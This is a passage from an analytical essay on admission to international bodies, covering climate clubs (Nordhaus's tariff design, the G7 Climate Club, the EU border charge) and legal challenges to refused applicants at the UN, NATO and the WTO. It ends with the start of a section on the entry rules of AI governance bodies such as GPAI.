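A poor country may have emitted little in the past and gained little from the industries that caused climate change. Under a single carbon price, it would have the same obligation as a rich country and face a tariff if it refused. Nordhaus accepts part of this objection. He would exempt countries below some level of income per person and apply the full obligations once they reached middle income.

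However, the burden doesn't always fall on poorer countries. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate what would happen if every country charged the globally ideal carbon tax, without payments between countries. Real consumption would fall by 3.1 per cent in Indonesia and 0.4 per cent in the EU, but rise by 4.5 per cent in India. An income threshold would therefore exempt some countries that might benefit from the club and do nothing for some middle-income countries that would lose.

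Members could instead pay countries that would lose by joining. Sælen, in *Side-payments*, studies clubs that grow in this way. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* describes redistribution as necessary to keep countries in when carbon pricing would otherwise erode their gains from trade. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, adds that cooperation is harder when climate damage and the costs of carbon taxes are unequal across countries.

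Nordhaus leaves payments out because he thinks they would make a club unstable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the division, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Any new division can be overturned in the same way. The problem comes from letting members bargain freely over shares. A formula fixed in the founding treaty, perhaps based on income per person, would avoid much of it, though the founders would still have to agree on the formula.

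### When a penalty is legitimate

Even a generous club would impose costs on countries that never agreed to its rules. Huseby and colleagues argue that this is permissible if the club meets five conditions. It must respect basic human rights and provide a substantial benefit that no other feasible institution could provide as well. Its members must do their own fair share. Its penalties must be proportionate, and it must have sound procedures for handling disagreement, including giving public reasons for how it divides the burden.

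These conditions rule out some clubs. Members that missed their own targets would have no right to penalise others, and if a club weakened the Paris Agreement, its benefits would have to substantially outweigh that damage. If a penalty would endanger basic rights in a poor country, rich members should carry more of the burden or penalise richer outsiders instead.

Proportionality is the hardest condition for a flat tariff to meet. Huseby and colleagues suggest that a penalty can reasonably equal at least the difference between a country's fair share and its actual contribution. An outsider would then pay as much as a member, so it would save nothing by staying out. With T equal to A, the joining condition A < T + B would hold for every state that gained anything from its own cuts, so a proportionate penalty would in theory be enough to bring everyone in.

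A flat tariff can't be set for each country in this way. In Nordhaus's American example, the United States would save $11.6 billion by staying out and lose $15.6 billion to the tariff, about a third more. For the world as a whole, though, he finds that penalties match harm fairly well. With a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 2 per cent, staying out would cost the 15 regions $102 billion in total, while the emissions they failed to cut would do $124 billion of harm to others.

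The treatment of partial effort is harder to defend. A country with a carbon price of $20 would face the same tariff as one with no carbon price, although its shortfall is much smaller. Nordhaus wants this sharp divide because it gives each government only two options, and a sliding scale would change which clubs are stable. Under a sliding scale, some countries might settle for a low price and a small tariff. That loss seems acceptable if the scale makes the penalties easier to justify, but none of these models shows how large it would be.

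### Entry without a vote

A state joins the club by adopting the carbon price that the founders publish, and it needs nobody's approval. This satisfies the first two tests of contestability better than OECD accession does, because there is one criterion and no final vote. Members also have little reason to want a veto, since a newcomer learns no secrets and pays its own costs. A dispute over entry would be about whether a state's carbon price is high enough, which an independent panel could decide on evidence without judging whether the state was like-minded.

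Outsiders would find it harder to change the carbon price itself. Assuming that each ton of emissions causes $25 of harm, Nordhaus calculates that the EU would be best off with a worldwide price of $38, the United States with $28, China with $14 and South Africa with $9. The price the founders choose therefore matters a good deal to everyone else. Huseby and colleagues want the membership terms to be periodically open to revision, partly so that outsiders who disagree with the current terms aren't discouraged from joining. But if a simple majority could revise the terms, the founders would again have reason to turn away states likely to vote for looser ones.

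The entry rule is also simple only if a country's carbon price can be measured. A government might charge $25 a ton and then subsidise diesel by the equivalent of $15, leaving drivers with an effective price of $10. It might exempt its steel industry, or claim that an old fuel tax counts as a carbon price. The rule also has to specify which emissions count. Nordhaus's model covers industrial carbon dioxide but not emissions from land use, so a country could meet the condition while clearing its forests.

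*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* proposes letting countries use any approach that achieves a comparable reduction in emissions. This is fairer to a government that prefers regulation to taxes, but it would make measurement even harder. Someone would have to estimate what emissions would have been without the regulation, and experts could reasonably disagree. If the members made that estimate themselves, they could keep out a state they disliked by finding fault with its figures. Entry would be secure only if an independent body measured every country's effort, including the founders', by a method published in advance.

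## The G7 Climate Club: open entry without penalties

The G7's Climate Club is as open as the club that Nordhaus proposed, but it doesn't penalize states that stay out. A state joins by declaring its support for the club's aims. The club began with seven countries in December 2022 and had about 50 members by November 2026, when it was still working out what counts as clean steel.

### How the carbon price dropped out

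In August 2021, five German ministries published a plan for a "cooperative and open climate club". *Perspectives on designing a climate club* (Kumar, Von Lüpke et al., 2022) traces what became of the plan. To join, a country would have had to commit to climate neutrality by 2050 and to limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Members would have worked towards a uniform minimum carbon price and perhaps a joint charge on carbon-intensive imports. The ministries wanted to prevent carbon leakage, in which production and its emissions move to countries with weaker climate policies. Clean Energy Wire reported that they presented the club partly as protection for energy-intensive industries.

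The parties that formed a government under Olaf Scholz that autumn put the minimum price and the border charge into their coalition agreement. Germany took over the G7 presidency in January 2022, and the club came first in its programme overview, according to Michele Stua, a researcher in Pisa. In May the G7's climate ministers backed the idea without specifying a design, according to *Turning the climate club into an effective alliance* (2022) by the think tank Agora Industry, which proposed combining the club with the EU's own border charge.

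At their June summit, the G7 leaders promised to work towards an "open, cooperative international Climate Club" by the end of the year. Kumar and colleagues identify two changes from the German plan. Carbon pricing had become one option among several, with no common or minimum price, and climate neutrality by 2050 was no longer a condition of entry. They suspect the second change was meant to win over China and India, whose targets were 2060 and 2070. In December the leaders approved the G7's *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022), which replaced the joint border charge with a "strategic dialogue" about leakage.

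The G7 could hardly have kept the common price, because the United States had no federal carbon price and was unlikely to adopt one. Kumar and colleagues considered a harmonised price unrealistic even within the G7. Canadian farmers, for instance, already thought their country's carbon tax put them at a disadvantage against American competitors. Germany gave up the common price so that the United States could be in the club.

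### What a new member promises

Under the terms of reference, the club is open to "climate-ambitious countries". A country that joins commits itself to four things:

- implementing the Paris Agreement fully and pursuing efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C
- moving faster towards net-zero emissions "by or around mid-century", and reflecting this in its national climate plans
- cutting emissions faster in each sector, particularly in industry
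- working for the club's objectives and promoting them in other forums.

Members' compliance can be checked only against the mid-century date, which is loosely worded. China could claim that 2060 is around mid-century, though India would struggle to say the same of 2070. The terms don't define "climate-ambitious" or name anyone to judge whether a country meets that description. The Climate Club's website describes joining as "unbureaucratic and simple" and directs interested countries to the secretariat.

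The founders invited interested states to join and help design the club during 2023, according to the German economy ministry's announcement, *G7 establishes Climate Club* (BMWK, 2022). Scholz told reporters that the club was not meant to be a G7 initiative (AP, *G7 establishes global club to fight climate change*, 2022). A task force of the G7 and partner governments was to settle the governance and membership rules. Yet the four commitments on the club's website in July 2024 were almost word for word those that the G7 had approved before anyone else joined. Newcomers may have been content with them because they were too broad for a government to find much to object to.

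All members jointly approve the work programme, the budget and any amendments, according to Down To Earth's *COP28*, a report on the club's launch. They elect two co-chairs for two-year terms. Germany and Chile served first, followed by Germany and Türkiye, as the Turkish Directorate of Climate Change's *Türkiye and Germany to Co-Chair the Climate Club* (2025) announced. The OECD and the International Energy Agency (IEA) have served as the interim secretariat. Some activities can go ahead with only the members that want to take part, so a reluctant member can't hold them up.

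Members compare their climate policies, discuss leakage and try to agree on how to measure industrial emissions. Developing countries can also get help through the Global Matchmaking Platform, which connects them with sources of technical advice and finance. The German environment ministry's *Meeting in Bonn* (Bundesumweltministerium, 2025) gives examples, including plans for cleaner steel and cement and research into which kinds of waste could fuel cement kilns. This help is the most valuable thing the club offers, but the terms of reference make it available to developing countries in general, not only to members. Cambodia was receiving help by June 2025. It was not on the list of members a year earlier, though it may have joined in between.

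### Who joined and who stayed out

Thirty-six countries took part in the Climate Club's full launch on 1 December 2023 at COP28, that year's UN climate conference. The club had 40 members in July 2024, counting the EU as one, and 46 in June 2025. In reports from COP31, in November 2026, WAM's *COP31* (2026) gives 53 countries, while Hindustan Times' *COP31 pushes industrial electrification, responsible AI as climate priorities* gives 50.

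The club's July 2024 member list included most rich democracies, as well as Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kenya and Vanuatu. It did not include China, India, Russia or Brazil, which are all among the world's largest emitters. None of them has probably joined since, because the club would have publicized it. The absence of China and India matters most, because the club concentrates on steel and cement and they are the two largest producers of both. If the G7 dropped the 2050 condition to attract them, the change did not work.

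The United States was also listed as a member, but it left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to MIA's *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). It therefore cannot keep the first and main commitment of the club's four. The terms of reference contain no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, so the United States still belongs to the club unless it has chosen to leave.

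The growth and the gaps in the club's membership both fit Nordhaus's condition for joining. Without a tariff, a state joins only if the promises are a light enough burden. Broad promises with no penalty for breaking them are almost no burden, so even a small benefit, such as help finding finance for a cement plant, is reason enough to join. But a government that sees any political drawback in joining a club that the G7 started loses little by declining.

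### The argument over how open to be

*Collaborating and Delivering on Climate Action through a Climate Club* (Stern and Lankes, 2022), commissioned by the German finance ministry, is the fullest defence of a wide membership. Stern and Lankes argue that the club needs size and coverage to make a difference, and that developing countries, which will produce most future emissions, should help lead and design it from the start. Countries could use any mix of policies that would achieve the climate goals. New members could sign up to broad aspirations at first, as long as they also committed to more specific action over time.

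Stern and Lankes also insist that the club strictly observe trade law, and warn that it could otherwise be "divisive and destructive". Trade law allows some restrictions for environmental purposes if they are non-discriminatory, well-founded and transparent. These conditions might permit a carefully designed border charge, but not Nordhaus's flat tariff. Stern and Lankes concede that the result would not really be a club and suggest calling it an alliance.

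*Towards an inclusive climate alliance with a balance of carrots and sticks* (Michaelowa, Censkowsky and colleagues, 2022) proposes an open but far more demanding coalition. Each member would charge a carbon price based on its economic capacity, but at least €50 a ton in 2025 and €100 in 2030. Members would end fossil-fuel subsidies by 2024, and those in the OECD would close their coal-fired power stations by 2030. A border charge would put pressure on outsiders, but the least developed countries would be exempt or refunded. Other outsiders could earn partial refunds as they moved towards the entry requirements, and could sell emission credits to members. The G7 would set out these terms in a legally binding agreement.

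Their proposal handles poor countries better than a flat tariff does, but its price floor makes it less open. According to the same paper, carbon prices in the big emerging economies were at best a tenth of the EU's, and a club based on carbon pricing could not then include the United States. Letting rich members pay more doesn't help a country that can't reach the minimum. The €100 floor is also higher than any price at which every country joined in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model.

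*The G7 Climate Club must reconcile coverage and commitment*, published in August 2022 by the American climate policy think tank C2ES, described the choice between broad membership and strong commitments. Admitting too many countries would leave the club with weak commitments and might take legitimacy from the UN negotiations, but demanding too much would alienate other countries and could harm the developing countries the club needed. C2ES expected the club to fall somewhere between Nordhaus's design and the Paris Agreement, which has nearly universal membership and lets each country set its own target.

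The club's commitments have ended up very close to those of the Paris Agreement, since a member's first promise is to implement that agreement. But it has far fewer members, about 50 against 196 parties when C2ES was writing. Stern and Lankes could fairly reply that they expected promises to be broad only at the beginning, but that defence depends on the promises becoming more specific. The entry terms had not changed by the summer of 2024.

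### Four years of work on steel and cement

In the 2022 terms of reference, members planned to find common definitions of near-zero-emission materials "as starting points". In November 2026 the club was planning to seek a common understanding during 2027 of which steel and cement products qualify, according to SteelOrbis' *COP31*. Members will also consider a joint target for increasing the market share of these products. Governments need a definition of clean steel before they can reserve part of their purchases for it. Progress is slow for a voluntary group of like-minded countries, although companies with different kinds of furnace have a lot of money at stake in the wording.

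The club's other work includes the first progress report on a pledge to expand markets for cleaner steel and cement. Türkiye's deputy environment minister announced the report at COP31, a year after the pledge was made. The club and the OECD have also produced guidance for countries that want to organise investment in industry.

It is hard to tell whether any of this has reduced emissions. Mary Warlick, the IEA's deputy executive director, told the COP31 meeting that announced projects in member countries could supply about 60 million tonnes of near-zero steel a year, but that committed demand was far lower. Even 60 million tonnes would be only about 3 per cent of current world steel production. According to SteelOrbis' *Antalya Green Industrialization Compact calls for greater investment in low-emission steel production*, near-zero steel and cement need more than $500 billion of investment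 between 2026 and 2035, and projects with a final go-ahead account for less than $20 billion, or under 4 per cent. These investment figures are worldwide, so they don't measure the club's own performance, but they do show how little a discussion forum can do about the shortage of buyers.

The club has also depended heavily on German sponsorship. Scholz's successor, Friedrich Merz, did not mention it on his visit to COP30 in November 2025, and it had appeared to the public to have stalled since the change of government, according to dpa-AFX's *Schneider will Klimaclub für grüne Industrie neu beleben*. Merz's environment minister was trying to revive it.

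### What other climate clubs have achieved

The Climate Club's record is fairly typical. In April 2026 Charlotte Unger of the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam published *Climate club politics*, a review of 136 publications on climate clubs found through a Google Scholar search for that term. She also looked at the clubs' websites to compare theory with practice. She reports that most of the publications analyse hypothetical clubs, often with economic models, and few examine real ones in any depth.

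No existing climate club imposes tariffs or a border charge. Most focus on raising awareness, exchanging technical knowledge, training officials and helping governments write policies. They range in size from the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, with 15 members, to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, with 223, many of which are not states. Many clubs start small and then try to grow. Members of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition told researchers that agreeing on common objectives became harder as the coalition grew, and in some large clubs members become inactive over time.

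Two studies that Unger reviews help explain why easy entry changes so little. One examined 93 climate alliances and found that concrete goals were rare. The other found that most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either had no coal in their energy mix when they joined, and so gave up nothing by promising to stop burning it, or were already close to phasing it out.

A numerical goal does not ensure that members act. About 160 countries have joined the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut methane emissions by 30 per cent by 2030. Four years after the pledge began, only a few had concrete plans, and fewer could show verified reductions.

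Unger's review is better evidence of what clubs do than of what they achieve. She notes that researchers rarely have enough data to attribute emission cuts to a club, and a search for "climate club" will miss studies of groups that call themselves alliances or partnerships. Unger also points out that it is unsurprising if clubs that ignore the design economists recommend fail to produce the promised results, but their failure doesn't show that the recommended design would work.

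The closest attempt came from the EU and the United States, which negotiated from 2021 to 2024 over a steel and aluminium club. It would have taxed steel imports whose emissions exceeded a threshold. The United States wanted to keep China out, and the two sides never reached agreement. Unger worries mainly about the legitimacy of such a club, because the EU and the United States are such large markets that their definition of clean steel could have become the global standard, including for poor exporters that had no part in writing it. Only about a tenth of the publications she reviewed mention justice or equity.

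### Two arrangements with firmer terms

The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, formed at COP30, has an entry condition that anyone can check. A country can join if it has a nationwide compliance carbon market, where the law requires companies to cover their emissions with permits or credits. State and provincial schemes can take part only as observers, according to ChemXplore's *EU, Brazil and China launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*. Brazil is to chair the coalition for its first two years, with China and the European Commission as co-chairs. New Zealand and Germany were the first members. The EU's priorities for the coalition include comparable carbon accounting and better offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere.

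After staying out of the Climate Club, China and Brazil helped found a coalition with a firmer entry condition. They helped design it, and its condition suits countries that have already chosen carbon markets. The condition is easy to verify because it only requires that a market exist. A market with a very low carbon price could still qualify, so the coalition will not by itself make any country's climate policy stricter.

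The EU's carbon border charge gives outsiders a much stronger incentive than the Climate Club does. It has no members, and Unger classes it as a domestic policy, not a club. Importers pay for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, at a price linked to EU permits, and can deduct any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. Suppose making a ton of steel emits two tons of carbon dioxide and the EU price is €80 per ton of carbon dioxide. Leaving aside adjustments for free permits, the importer owes €160 if the exporting country has no carbon price, €100 if the producer has already paid €30 per ton of carbon dioxide there, and nothing if it has paid €80. No one has to apply for this credit or convince the EU that the exporting country is like-minded.

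Unlike Nordhaus's flat tariff, the charge rewards partial effort and lets the exporter's government keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. But the incentive depends on how much a country sells to the EU. If a country makes 100 million tons of this steel and sends 5 million to the EU, raising its carbon price from €30 to €80 would save its exporters €500 million in border charges but cost its whole steel industry €10 billion. The government would collect that €10 billion and could return some of it, but the steelmakers would probably still object.

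| | Climate Club | Carbon market coalition | EU border charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Four broad commitments | A nationwide compliance carbon market | A carbon price already paid on the goods |
| What a country gains | Exchange of policies, help in finding finance | A part in work on common carbon accounting | A lower charge on its exports |
| What it loses otherwise | Very little | A seat in the discussions | Up to the full charge |
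| Who sets the terms | The members | The founders and members | The EU alone |

Exporters have no vote on how the EU calculates the charge. At COP31 Özlem Bakırel, a board member of the Turkish steelmaker Kardemir, complained that the default emission values don't adequately reflect how Turkish plants make steel. Most Turkish plants melt scrap in electric furnaces, which emit less than blast furnaces. She has an obvious commercial interest, but her proposal to use independently audited figures for each product is sensible, and any producer could ask to be judged by the same standard. Unger adds that countries in the global South have less capacity to comply with the rules.

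The European Parliament research briefing *G7 climate club* (2023) suggested that the Climate Club could help with the difficulties the border charge creates. This may be the club's most useful role. Türkiye co-chairs it and the EU is a member, so Turkish officials have a regular forum for complaints like Bakırel's, though the EU can ignore them.

### What the open door is worth

The Climate Club brings rich and poor countries together at little cost, and it has kept them working on technical questions that UN negotiators have no time for. Open entry is safe, as it would be in Nordhaus's club, because new members learn no secrets. The vague entry criteria and the lack of an appeal are tolerable because a country that was turned away would lose almost nothing. But as long as countries lose so little by staying out, the club has no means of persuading a reluctant emitter to change its policies.

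The terms of reference leave a way to change this, because they let a subset of members go ahead without the others. A few large economies could agree to buy only near-zero steel for public works and open those contracts to producers from any country that made the same promise. They could then withhold a valuable market from countries that did not, and reluctant members could not veto the arrangement. However, governments that readily signed a mid-century promise would argue over the definition of near-zero steel, because it would determine who got the contracts.

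## When a refused applicant challenges the decision

An appeal matters less for the Climate Club than for the United Nations or NATO, where a refused country loses something it can't get elsewhere. Few international bodies let a rejected applicant appeal, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has twice ruled on whether UN members could lawfully keep an applicant out. States that want to join the WTO's agreement on government contracts can't appeal to a court, so they bargain with the agreement's members instead.

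### The deadlock over UN membership

Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to any peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and, in the organisation's judgment, is able and willing to carry them out. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, admits new states on the recommendation of the Security Council. In the 1940s, a recommendation needed the votes of seven of the Council's eleven members, and any of the five permanent members could veto it.

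The Cold War soon blocked this procedure. The United States and its allies had enough votes to keep out Soviet allies, and the Soviet Union vetoed applicants that the West supported. In 1947 the Soviet Union said it would vote for Italy and Finland only if the Council also admitted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The Assembly asked the Court whether a member could lawfully make its consent depend on conditions outside Article 4, such as the admission of other states.

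### A complete list of conditions

In the International Court of Justice's *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the judges ruled by nine to six that members may not add to the admission conditions in Article 4 of the UN Charter. The majority found five conditions there: an applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, be able to carry them out and be willing to do so. They held that this list was complete because a right to add conditions would give members almost unlimited discretion. They considered a demand that other states also be admitted to be clearly a new condition, since it was unrelated to the applicant's own fitness.

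The ruling left members wide discretion. They could consider any political factor that they could reasonably and in good faith connect with the five conditions, which the majority called "very wide and very elastic". A government that disliked an applicant could always question whether it was peace-loving. The majority also held that members must follow Article 4 when they vote, but that the reasons in a member's mind were "subject to no control", so the judges could rule only on what members said about their votes.

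*Dissenting Opinion of Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read* (1948) argued that the five conditions were necessary but not sufficient. Some treaties let a state join by declaring that it does so, but the Charter leaves the decision to two political bodies, whose members are entitled to consider a question from every angle. The dissenters also cited the 1945 conference that drafted the Charter, where the committee responsible for the conditions had not ruled out any kind of consideration. The majority had declined to look at this history because it thought the text was clear. The only limits the dissenters accepted were that members must act in good faith and in line with the UN's purposes.

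The dissenters also noticed that separating votes from statements would let a member vote for a reason it was forbidden to mention in the debate, which would reward governments for hiding their motives. The majority's reading protects applicants much better on paper, but the dissenters were right that no legal mechanism existed to correct a vote that broke the Charter.

### Why the ruling changed so little

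The Court's opinion was advisory, so it bound nobody. India's delegate urged the Assembly to give it the same respect as a binding decision, according to a United Nations record of the debate. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, denied that there was an opinion at all. Two of the nine judges in the majority had written separately that political considerations could count, and Vyshinsky added them to the six dissenters to get a majority of eight out of fifteen, according to a New Zealand report to parliament kept by the National Library of New Zealand. Other delegates replied that nine judges had voted for the Court's conclusions. The Assembly recommended by 32 votes to 11 that members follow those conclusions.

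The Soviet Union kept vetoing applicants, including Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in 1952, although the other ten Council members had voted for all five. These were its 51st to 55th vetoes, according to Time's *United Nations Five More Nyets*. In the same debate its delegate offered to stop vetoing eight other countries if the Council admitted Mongolia and four Soviet allies in Europe, the kind of condition the judges had ruled out four years earlier.

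Some governments hoped that the Assembly could admit states without the Council. Argentina had raised the case of Italy and other applicants that had won seven Council votes and still failed. In *Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of a State* (1950), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to two that the Assembly can admit a state only after the Council recommends it. One written statement had suggested that the Assembly could treat the lack of a recommendation as an unfavourable one and admit the state anyway. The Court answered that this would take away an important power that the Charter gives the Council. This left applicants with a right to fair consideration that they could not enforce against a permanent member.

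### The package deal of 1955

Governments eventually ended the deadlock with the kind of bargain that the Court had said was unlawful. The United Nations yearbook for 1955 gives a vote-by-vote account of the negotiations. Canada and 27 other countries proposed that the Council consider all eighteen pending applications that raised no problem of unification, which left out divided Korea and Vietnam. Cuba wanted the text to mention Article 4's conditions and the 1948 opinion, but an Assembly committee rejected its amendments by about five to one. Australia's delegate admitted that he was reluctantly sacrificing Article 4 because he thought the UN would gain more than it lost. The Assembly approved the proposal by 52 votes to 2. Cuba and China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted against it.

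The deal nearly collapsed in the Council on 13 December. China vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed thirteen other countries on the list. That left four Soviet allies, and the Council refused to recommend them on their own. The next day the Soviet Union proposed the same list without Mongolia and Japan. The Council approved it, and the Assembly admitted all sixteen countries that evening.

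Both bodies voted on each country separately, so they followed the 1948 ruling in form while carrying out a trade. The elastic conditions made this easier because governments could find that almost any applicant met them. Britain's delegate promised to judge the candidates with the "utmost limit of benevolence". Ten of the Council's eleven members voted to add Japan to the list, but the Soviet Union vetoed it and then insisted on linking Japan's admission to Mongolia's. Japan was admitted in 1956 and Mongolia in 1961.

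Each side gained something from the trade and wanted to avoid blame if it failed. A State Department paper warned that any member seen to block an overall solution would earn the ill will of most of the others. The United States still objected to admitting the Soviet allies, but it abstained instead of vetoing them. China and Cuba cited the Court's 1948 opinion against the deal, even though the Council's president thought that no candidate was likely to get in without one. Ten of the eleven countries whose applications were awaiting reconsideration in 1948 joined in 1955, more than seven years after the opinion.

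### Greece's promise not to object

In 2011, the country now called North Macedonia won a binding ruling against Greece, which had kept it out of NATO. When Yugoslavia broke up, Greece objected to its new neighbour calling itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In an Interim Accord of 1995, Greece promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations to which Greece belonged, unless the neighbour would be called something other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia" there, its provisional name at the UN. Either country could take disputes about the accord to the Court, except the dispute over the name itself.

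The promise worked at first, and the country joined several organisations that Greece already belonged to. But at the Bucharest summit in April 2008, NATO's allies declined to invite it until the two countries had settled their dispute over its name. The country sued Greece that November, and the International Court of Justice found in *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011) that Greece had broken its promise. The vote was fifteen to one, according to UN News' *Greece breached accord with former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2011).

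NATO's allies decide by consensus without a formal vote, so Greece had never cast a veto that the judges could examine. The judges held that this made no difference, because Greece's promise covered its own conduct, whether or not that conduct had caused NATO's decision. Greek letters and officials' statements showed that Greece had made settling the name dispute its "decisive criterion" for accepting the country.

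The judges also rejected Greece's defences. Greece pointed out that its neighbour intended to call itself Macedonia inside NATO, but the judges replied that the accord's exception did not cover the name a country used for itself. Greece then argued that its rights under earlier treaties, such as NATO's, took priority over the accord. The judges thought this would make the promise meaningless, since a member can normally expect a right to give its view on admissions. Finally, Greece accused its neighbour of breaking the accord first. The judges found that the neighbour's army had used a prohibited symbol at least once, but did not accept this as an excuse for Greece's objection.

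The country won a declaration that Greece had violated its obligation (Georgievski, *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 5 December 2011*), but the judges refused to order Greece not to repeat the violation (tportal, *ICJ*, 2011). The country had not asked the Court to reverse NATO's decision, and the Court could not have ordered NATO to invite it, because only states can be parties to its cases. The allies' condition therefore remained in place.

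In June 2018 the two governments agreed on the name North Macedonia, and the country joined NATO in March 2020, almost twelve years after the Bucharest summit. It got in by conceding what Greece had no right to demand in return for its consent. The judgment may have helped the country in the negotiations, but the agreement came more than six years later, after both countries had changed governments, so it is hard to give the Court much credit.

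A promise like Greece's is still worth copying because it restricted a veto before any dispute over a particular application and named a court to enforce the restriction. Applicants that a single partner has kept out of the MTCR have no such promise to rely on. But the case also depended on Greece's openness about its motive. Greece never claimed to have objected for any other reason, so the judges did not decide whether it could have. A more careful government would have given a different reason or said nothing in public.

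### Bargaining over government contracts

Applicants to the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement never receive a refusal that they could challenge. The agreement's parties open some of their government contracts to bids from one another's firms. It is plurilateral, meaning it binds only the WTO members that choose to join. Baker McKenzie (2019) quotes the WTO's description of the agreement as "potentially open to all WTO members", on terms that each applicant negotiates with the existing parties.

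An applicant starts with an offer that lists the public bodies, goods and services it would open to foreign bidders. According to a WTO outline of the procedure, the parties ask questions and request improvements in one or more rounds, and they review the applicant's procurement laws. Developing countries can propose transitional measures in their first offer.

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to begin the process of joining the Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), and it applied in December 2007, according to the trade blog Djaghe. In October 2019 it submitted its sixth revised offer, which improved foreign bidders' access to contracts from local governments and universities. *Major ICs cautiously welcome China's latest offer for acceding to GPA* (Kanth, 2019) quotes a trade envoy who expected the offer would allow China to join the next year. The parties welcomed the offer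 and asked for more time to study it. China had still not joined at the end of 2025.

It is hard to say how far the parties are to blame for this. When WTO members later reviewed China's trade policy, they complained that China closed important sectors to foreign firms and encouraged its public bodies to buy from domestic producers. Those are reasonable concerns for governments deciding whether to open their own contracts to Chinese firms, and they are much more relevant to the agreement than a country's name is to NATO.

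Much smaller economies also face delays. Albania and Costa Rica expected to join the WTO procurement agreement in 2025. Albania submitted its final offer in January, and Costa Rica revised its final offer in May and June. Djaghe's *WTO procurement agreement modest developments in 2025* reports that concerns from one party held up Costa Rica and concerns from two held up Albania. The parties were still discussing pending accessions in March 2026, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Government Procurement Committee discusses GPA implementation, progress in accessions* (2026).

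Bargaining of this kind can fail even when everyone would gain from a deal. Suppose membership is worth 10 points to an applicant, and the terms it has offered already impose a burden of 7. Three parties each ask for a further concession that adds 2. The applicant could accept one of these requests and still gain, but accepting all three would bring the burden to 13. Each party would be better off accepting the original offer than losing the applicant, but each may hold out in the hope that the others drop their demands.

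Negotiated terms do have a justification, since Gilligan's work suggests that an agreement can include more countries if its obligations differ between them. Governments also have very different markets to offer, so a single rule that suited Costa Rica might require far too little of China.

### Agreements open to any state that meets the terms

Bernard Hoekman, an economist, and Charles Sabel, a legal scholar, argue for a more open kind of plurilateral agreement, mainly for cooperation on regulation. Willing countries would agree on rules in one field, and any other country that could meet them could join later. For instance, members might accept one another's safety inspections of medical devices, and a country with reliable inspectors could join without offering to cut its tariffs. The founders could move ahead without waiting for the whole WTO, and outsiders would know in advance what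 they had to do to join.

This works best where members need the same thing from every newcomer. A poorly inspected device is dangerous whether it comes from a large country or a small one, so members have little reason to bargain over the standard. But they would still have to decide whether an applicant's inspectors were good enough. If each member could judge that for itself, members could keep out a qualified applicant even though the agreement was formally open, as happened at the UN in 1948.

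Any WTO member can also block the founders from adding their plurilateral agreement to the organisation's rules, even if it has no intention of joining the agreement, because the addition requires consensus. The founders could make a separate treaty instead, but they would lose access to the WTO's staff and its procedures for settling disputes.

### A review that could secure entry

None of these remedies was enough to get an applicant in.

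| Remedy | What the applicant got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UN advisory opinions, 1948 and 1950 | A legal standard that members could ignore | Sixteen countries joined in 1955 through a package deal |
| Judgment against Greece, 2011 | A declaration that Greece had broken its promise | The country joined NATO in 2020 after changing its name |
| Procurement negotiations | Repeated chances to improve its offer | China had not joined after eighteen years |

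In both court cases, the objecting state could still block the applicant after the judges had ruled. A stronger review would require an objecting member to give written reasons, tied to a published criterion, within a fixed time. If it gave none, the others would treat it as having consented. An independent panel would then check the reasons against the evidence. This would work only if the criteria were fairly specific, because a panel can decide whether a country has passed a law or admitted inspectors but would struggle to decide whether it is peace-loving.

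The panel's finding would also need some effect on admission. A cautious charter could let the panel cancel a bad refusal and send the application back to the members. An objecting state might then invent a new reason, but it would have to defend that one too. A stricter charter could admit the applicant automatically unless the members unanimously rejected the panel's finding. The WTO uses the same rule to adopt panel reports in trade disputes. Even so, the United States disabled the WTO's appeal body by blocking the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, it had too few to hear cases. A charter that removed members' veto over applicants would therefore also have to stop them from vetoing appointments to the panel.

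Even an imperfect review could make a large difference in a body that decides by consensus. If each of 30 members independently had a 2 per cent chance of blocking a qualified applicant over an unrelated quarrel, the applicant would have about a 45 per cent chance of meeting at least one veto. A review that discouraged or overturned three quarters of such objections would reduce that chance to about 14 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but vetoes can keep out many good candidates even when each member rarely uses one.

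Members of a security alliance would probably refuse to let a panel choose their allies. They might have secret evidence against an applicant, or distrust its government for reasons that the published criteria don't cover. The dissenting judges of 1948 similarly worried that nobody could list in advance every political fact that might matter. A charter could partly address this concern by letting members reject an applicant on other grounds if, say, two thirds of them agreed and said publicly that they were using this power. This would let them keep out a widely distrusted state without letting one member block an applicant over a private grievance.

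## How existing international AI bodies admit states

Governments that want a say in how the world governs AI can now join two general-purpose organisations with very different entry terms. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which works within the OECD, looks for a commitment to human rights and admits a country only if every existing member agrees. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, claims to be open to any state. Neither gives its members many benefits that it can deny to outsiders, so a country would lose far less by being refused than it would if NATO refused it. But their entry rules affect whether AI governance splits into rival camps.

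### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI began in 2020 with 15 members, including the European Union, and promotes responsible AI through policy papers and joint projects. In 2023 its members failed to agree on new terms for the OECD to host its secretariat. According to a concept note by GPAI (2024), they considered moving the secretariat elsewhere but decided to merge GPAI with the OECD's AI work.

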